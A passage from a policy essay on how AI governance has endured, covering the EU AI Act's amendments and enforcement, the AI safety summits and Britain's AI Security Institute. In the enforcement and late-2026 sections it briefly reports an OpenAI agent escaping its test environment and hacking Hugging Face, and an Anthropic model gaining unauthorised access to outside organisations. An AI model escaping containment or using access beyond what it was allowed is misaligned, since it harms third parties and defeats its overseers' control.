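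### What makes the Act hard to undo

Only the Commission can propose an amendment to the Act, and the Parliament and the Council must then approve the same text, so each stage is a veto point. Approval in the Council normally takes at least 15 governments that represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

These rules put the duties on general-purpose models at risk before the Act passed but have protected them since. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy needed one more government to block the duties. To repeal them now, the three would need the support of the Commission, the Parliament and at least twelve more governments.

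People and companies have also adapted to the Act. Wilkinson and colleagues report that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now expects developers to have drafted their documentation and appointed representatives in the EU, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm sells such representation, so it is one of the businesses with a stake in keeping the rules.

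The Act also has its own institutions. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that an Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one from a civil society group and one from a Portuguese AI company, and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026).

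The Act's opponents have also organised. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. The voting rules therefore explain the Act's durability better than the interests that have formed around it.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission tested both explanations on 19 November 2025, when it proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* recounts. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have applied automatically. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this the very last minute. Trump revoked Biden's order in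 a day, but this postponement took more than eight months even though both institutions wanted it.

| Part of the Act | Origin | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | Mostly 2021 proposal | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Added 2022–2023 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | Added 2023 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
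| High-risk duties, listed uses | 2021 proposal | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, regulated products | 2021 proposal | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Added 2026 | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendments left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, replaces points (a) and (c) of Article 113, the Act's timetable, but leaves point (b) alone. Under point (b), which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces, the chapter on general-purpose models applies from 2 August 2025. The fines and the Commission's investigative powers apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. Steptoe reads the amendments the same way in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.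 Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026).

So far, the part added during the surge has held better than the high-risk rules from 2021, but this doesn't show that the surge created stronger political support. The amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact points for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The general-purpose duties could start without the standards or the national authorities, because developers had the code of practice from July 2025 and the AI Office supervises them directly. The bans in the 2021 proposal didn't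 depend on technical standards either, and they also took effect on schedule. Whether each part was ready to apply explains the pattern better than when it was added to the text. Delays at the standards bodies, which might have been expected to make the Act harder to undo, gave legislators a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

Another possible reason is that the costs of the high-risk duties fall on thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, while those of the systemic-risk duties fall on a handful of developers, most of them American. The amendments gave European industry a further concession by moving machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into separate product law.

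In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would have covered the general-purpose duties, and the Commission refused. The legislators settled the Omnibus before OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins became public in July 2026, so those incidents can't explain why the duties' dates didn't change. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, announced that April, may have helped keep them in place.

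The Omnibus changed the general-purpose rules in two smaller ways. It widened the AI Office's powers to cover most AI systems that companies build on their own models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the code of practice through a formal legal act, on the grounds that such codes have "limited legal effect".

The nudification ban is a case of layering, since legislators who were willing to delay the Act were also willing to add to it. The ban covers systems designed to make sexualised images of this kind and systems that foreseeably make them for lack of reasonable safeguards. Before the ban, when the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, it had to use a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act,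 putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

For their first year, the duties on general-purpose models applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the procedure. Officials can demand access to a model's weights and source code, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would track what they examine. In urgent cases they can keep a model off the market before they open formal proceedings. These powers go well beyond the reporting that Biden's order required. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU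 AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Its hardest case so far concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Office's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

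Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches these incidents at all, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the exemption applies, the duties don't cover some of the most alarming behaviour yet seen from AI models. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could restrict or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not yet fined anyone under the general-purpose rules. Until it does, or a court rules on the exemption, the dates in the statute are weak evidence of how much the duties constrain developers.

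### Influence abroad

A law can also become entrenched when other countries copy it. The "Brussels Effect" is the EU's record of setting rules that the rest of the world follows, because governments imitate them or because companies find it cheaper to apply one standard everywhere. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that this effect had "yet to materialize in AI". Many potential imitators had turned away from binding regulation or towards deals with the United States and China. They also called the code of practice "highly contested" and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure because it isn't binding.

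They are right about the code, and the Omnibus has since confirmed its modest legal status. But the underlying duties are in the Act, so a company that abandoned the code would still have to show that it complied in some other way.

South Korea is the best counterexample to their claim about imitation. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's law, it puts duties on AI in sensitive fields such as health care and hiring, and it adds safety duties for the models trained with the most computation. But the two laws differ greatly. South Korea sets the computation threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the American figure rather than the European one, and caps fines at 30 million won, about $20,000. Japan's AI law of May 2025 has no penalties at all. South Korea's law shows that the EU's approach has some appeal abroad, but neither country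 has adopted anything close to the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

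## The summits and safety institutes after Bletchley Park

Britain's approach to AI changed within months of ChatGPT's release. In its white paper of March 2023, the government proposed no new law or regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five general principles. By November it was hosting a summit on the dangers of advanced models and had founded an institute to test them. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, argues that a sense of crisis caused the shift, because warnings of "existential threats" led policymakers to treat AI as a danger to all of humanity.

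The history of Britain's AI Safety Institute supports her. The government funded its predecessor before alarm about AI peaked, but the alarm changed what the government spent the money on. In April 2023 the government gave £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, largely to build up British capability in AI. In late May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June. By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was working on safety, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

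It did not change the government's view of regulation. Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate, and the government kept the white paper's approach the following year.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

The Bletchley Declaration was not binding and committed its signatories to very little. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies in response, accepting that these might differ. They also promised to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024.

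The list of signatories was more remarkable, since it included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. Sunak refused to withdraw China's invitation when Liz Truss, his predecessor, publicly urged him to. But China did not join a second statement the next day, in which ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help to test models before release.

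People had proposed stronger measures that year. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the UN secretary-general welcomed the idea. There is little sign that governments came close to adopting either proposal at Bletchley. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance*, published days before the summit, predicted that it would not deliver an international regulatory framework but might be an important first step. By Capoccia and Kelemen's standard, the live options in 2023 were whether to hold a summit, whom to invite and whether to found an institute, and did not include a treaty.

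### Critics of the narrow agenda

Before the meeting, O'Sullivan (2023) wrote in *AI Safety Summit* that it would concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI development. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that existing systems were already causing harm and that there was no agreed way to decide which models counted as "frontier".

Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* (2024) criticizes the summit along with two other early initiatives, the G7's Hiroshima process and a set of reports from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. She finds that in all three, governments treated generative AI mainly as a problem of managing risk, rarely asked what the technology was for, and gave the public little say in decisions. The result is a paradox, in which a narrow group of people governs a technology that huge numbers of people use. She compares this approach to the "technological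 fix", the belief that engineers can solve social problems without involving society.

Ulnicane also writes that a few developed countries dominated these initiatives. That description fits the G7 and the second-day statement on testing better than the declaration, whose signatories included Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia. Her point about the public is harder to answer. Still, a narrow agenda has a practical advantage, because a government can hire people to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but it is much less clear whom it should hire to decide what AI is for.

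### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Later hosts widened the agenda, partly in the direction that critics such as Ulnicane wanted.

| Summit | Main text | Stated aim | Signatories | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Understand and manage the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Main subject |
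| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | 10 countries and the EU, without China | One of three goals |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Wider access, sustainability and trust | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the US or UK | One item in a list of priorities |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Spread AI's benefits, especially to developing countries | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, UK and China | One of seven themes |

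At Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States did not sign the statement. Britain didn't either, but its officials objected that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little on national security. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the summit signalled a commitment to accelerating AI and that the appetite for significant regulation had waned.

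The US and Britain signed again in New Delhi, but by then the text contained less for a reluctant government to object to. Its provisions on secure and trustworthy AI relied on voluntary cooperation and shared technical resources. Much of the discussion of extreme risks happened at side events, such as the one covered in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, where the organiser, Nicolas Miailhe, warned policymakers about the enormous sums going into the race for more powerful AI.

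Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The series has lasted, but largely through conversion, as successive hosts turned a meeting about catastrophic risk into one about access and investment. Naming a next host keeps the meetings going but does not protect their original subject, because each host sets its own agenda.

### What continued alongside the declarations

Two by-products of the early summits have lasted better than their declarations.

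At Seoul, 16 companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would tell that a model was approaching them and what it would do then. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. By March 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written theirs before Seoul, so the summit spread an existing practice. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice have since made the frameworks harder to abandon.

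The other by-product is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley to review the scientific evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the British institute provides its secretariat. An interim version came out before Seoul, and full editions followed before Paris and New Delhi. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, which about 30 other countries supported. The report is not binding, but people use it. Chatham House, for example, took its classification of AI crises from the 2025 edition.

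### Britain's institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks, crime, and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or free speech. It continued its core work of testing models before release, so the change was smaller than the new name suggests.

AISI's record is good. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with recruiting talented engineers into government for less than private-sector pay. Other countries' institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. As AI minister, Narayan (2026) said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI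 had over a hundred technical staff.

AISI cannot compel any company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The developers restored access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who conclude that Britain can no longer assume it will have access.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to set binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers then spoke of a bill that would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of government. They delayed it in early 2025 while trying to stay close to the Trump administration, and by September 2026, the Guardian reported, the plan had lapsed. Binding rules in Britain are a better candidate for a missed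 alternative than the licensing proposals in Congress, because the party that promised them to voters went on to govern with a large majority. Even so, a British law would not have completely solved September's problem, because Parliament could forbid companies to sell untested models in Britain but could not stop Washington from asking American companies to keep a model at home.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, has been slow to revive the idea. At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier model in Britain. A lawyer told Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that this overstated the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit rather than a ban. Two weeks later Narayan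 promised to legislate "wherever necessary", and *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported plans to change existing legislation and create a new way of responding to AI incidents. By December the government planned to seek an international agreement first and consider a dedicated AI law afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

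AISI has nonetheless survived three prime ministers and a change of governing party, while Biden's executive order and the summits' original agenda did not last. Its staff, its software and the usefulness of its advice protect it in the absence of a statute, and all three have grown with time, as path dependence requires. In the autumn Budget the government set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, although it has not said how much of this will go to AISI.

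### The network of institutes

Other governments quickly copied the British model. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes, and in November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met for the first time in San Francisco, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US. They aimed to develop a common understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them, and ran joint tests of models to compare their methods.

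In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over its coordination. The new name dropped "safety", as the American and British institutes had already done, and the network's stated purpose narrowed to the science of testing. This probably helped to keep the Trump administration in the network. A government that dislikes regulation can take part in work on measuring models' abilities without having to regulate, and could still use the measurements if it changed its mind. But membership did not stop the White House from trying to shut AISI out nine months later.

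### Does agreement need a disaster?

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that efforts of this kind cannot produce binding international rules. The United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights. Smaller powers fear losing access to the technology. On this view, better-designed summits will not change these interests.

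A crisis might change them. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the Basel III rules for banks. A crisis leaves less time for decisions and makes inaction look worse than agreement. But it does not guarantee good rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. Chatham House lists four factors that decide the outcome: how leaders frame the event, whether someone has legitimate authority to act, whether channels for coordination already exist and whether the main players' incentives align.

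In critical juncture theory, the disaster is a permissive condition, and institutions built beforehand are among the productive conditions. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, 2023 was too early to be a critical juncture for international rules, but AISI and the network could matter a great deal in a later one.

Their history is somewhat selective. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They acted on scientific measurements, before most people had suffered any harm. No disaster prompted the Council of Europe's convention on AI either, a binding treaty that the US, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024. But the convention supports their claim that rivalry keeps agreements weak, because it leaves each government wide discretion over private companies.

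### Late 2026: Bletchley's legacy or new alarm?

Events since the summer have tested the argument. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, Breese describes reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada. These incidents were serious but far smaller than Chernobyl, and several international initiatives followed.

**The US-China dialogue.** Axios reported that after a summit with China in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US officials also said the two leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks included this. Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended such back-channels as preparation for a crisis, so the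 deadlock they described has eased a little without a disaster.

Little of this came from Bletchley. The dialogue follows more closely from the talks on AI that Biden and Xi agreed to in November 2023, two weeks after the summit. Those talks led to one meeting in Geneva and, in 2024, to a joint statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The incidents of summer 2026 are a better explanation for both countries' willingness to talk again that year than the Bletchley declaration they had signed three years before.

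In September King Charles invited leaders of AI companies to Dumfries House in Scotland, and on 4 December they published the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) connects them to growing concern about whether humans can keep control of AI. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), they call for caution at the frontier, human accountability and a fair sharing of benefits, and are not meant as a system of regulation. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, whereas Ditchley calls the companies participants. The companies had promised something more specific at Seoul, where they agreed to set thresholds and stop if they could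 not stay below them. The principles have a thin link to Bletchley, since Ditchley helped run a preparatory discussion with Chinese participants before the 2023 summit.

**The G20.** Britain's plans are the most ambitious. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the US and China, for 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

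- humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the US hands over the presidency. Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the Manchester summit is due in November 2027.

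*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces Burnham's explanation of the timing to a committee of MPs on 30 November. The concerns he cited were all new. He said that some AI companies had told him governments needed to intervene, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The work and pensions ministry had also just suffered an attack that he believed AI had helped to carry out.

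He also quoted a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. Its staff believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to oversee and control them. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset".

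The letter cannot have started the G20 plan, because Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the centre of the presidency. The presidency rotates, so Britain would have held it even without the Bletchley summit. But without AISI, the prime minister would have depended on the companies for technical advice, and he would have had no staff to draft the standards or offer to other countries. New alarm probably explains why Britain acted in late 2026, and the institute explains much of what it could propose. The summit series explains very little, and Burnham has taken his proposals to the G20 instead.

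Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs the support of the US and China. According to the March paper he co-wrote with Wilkinson, the difficulty will be access to confidential models, which China cannot accept. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts in his third guardrail might work inside the AI companies, which would probably require such access. In September, the White House was reluctant to give even Britain's testers early access to American models.
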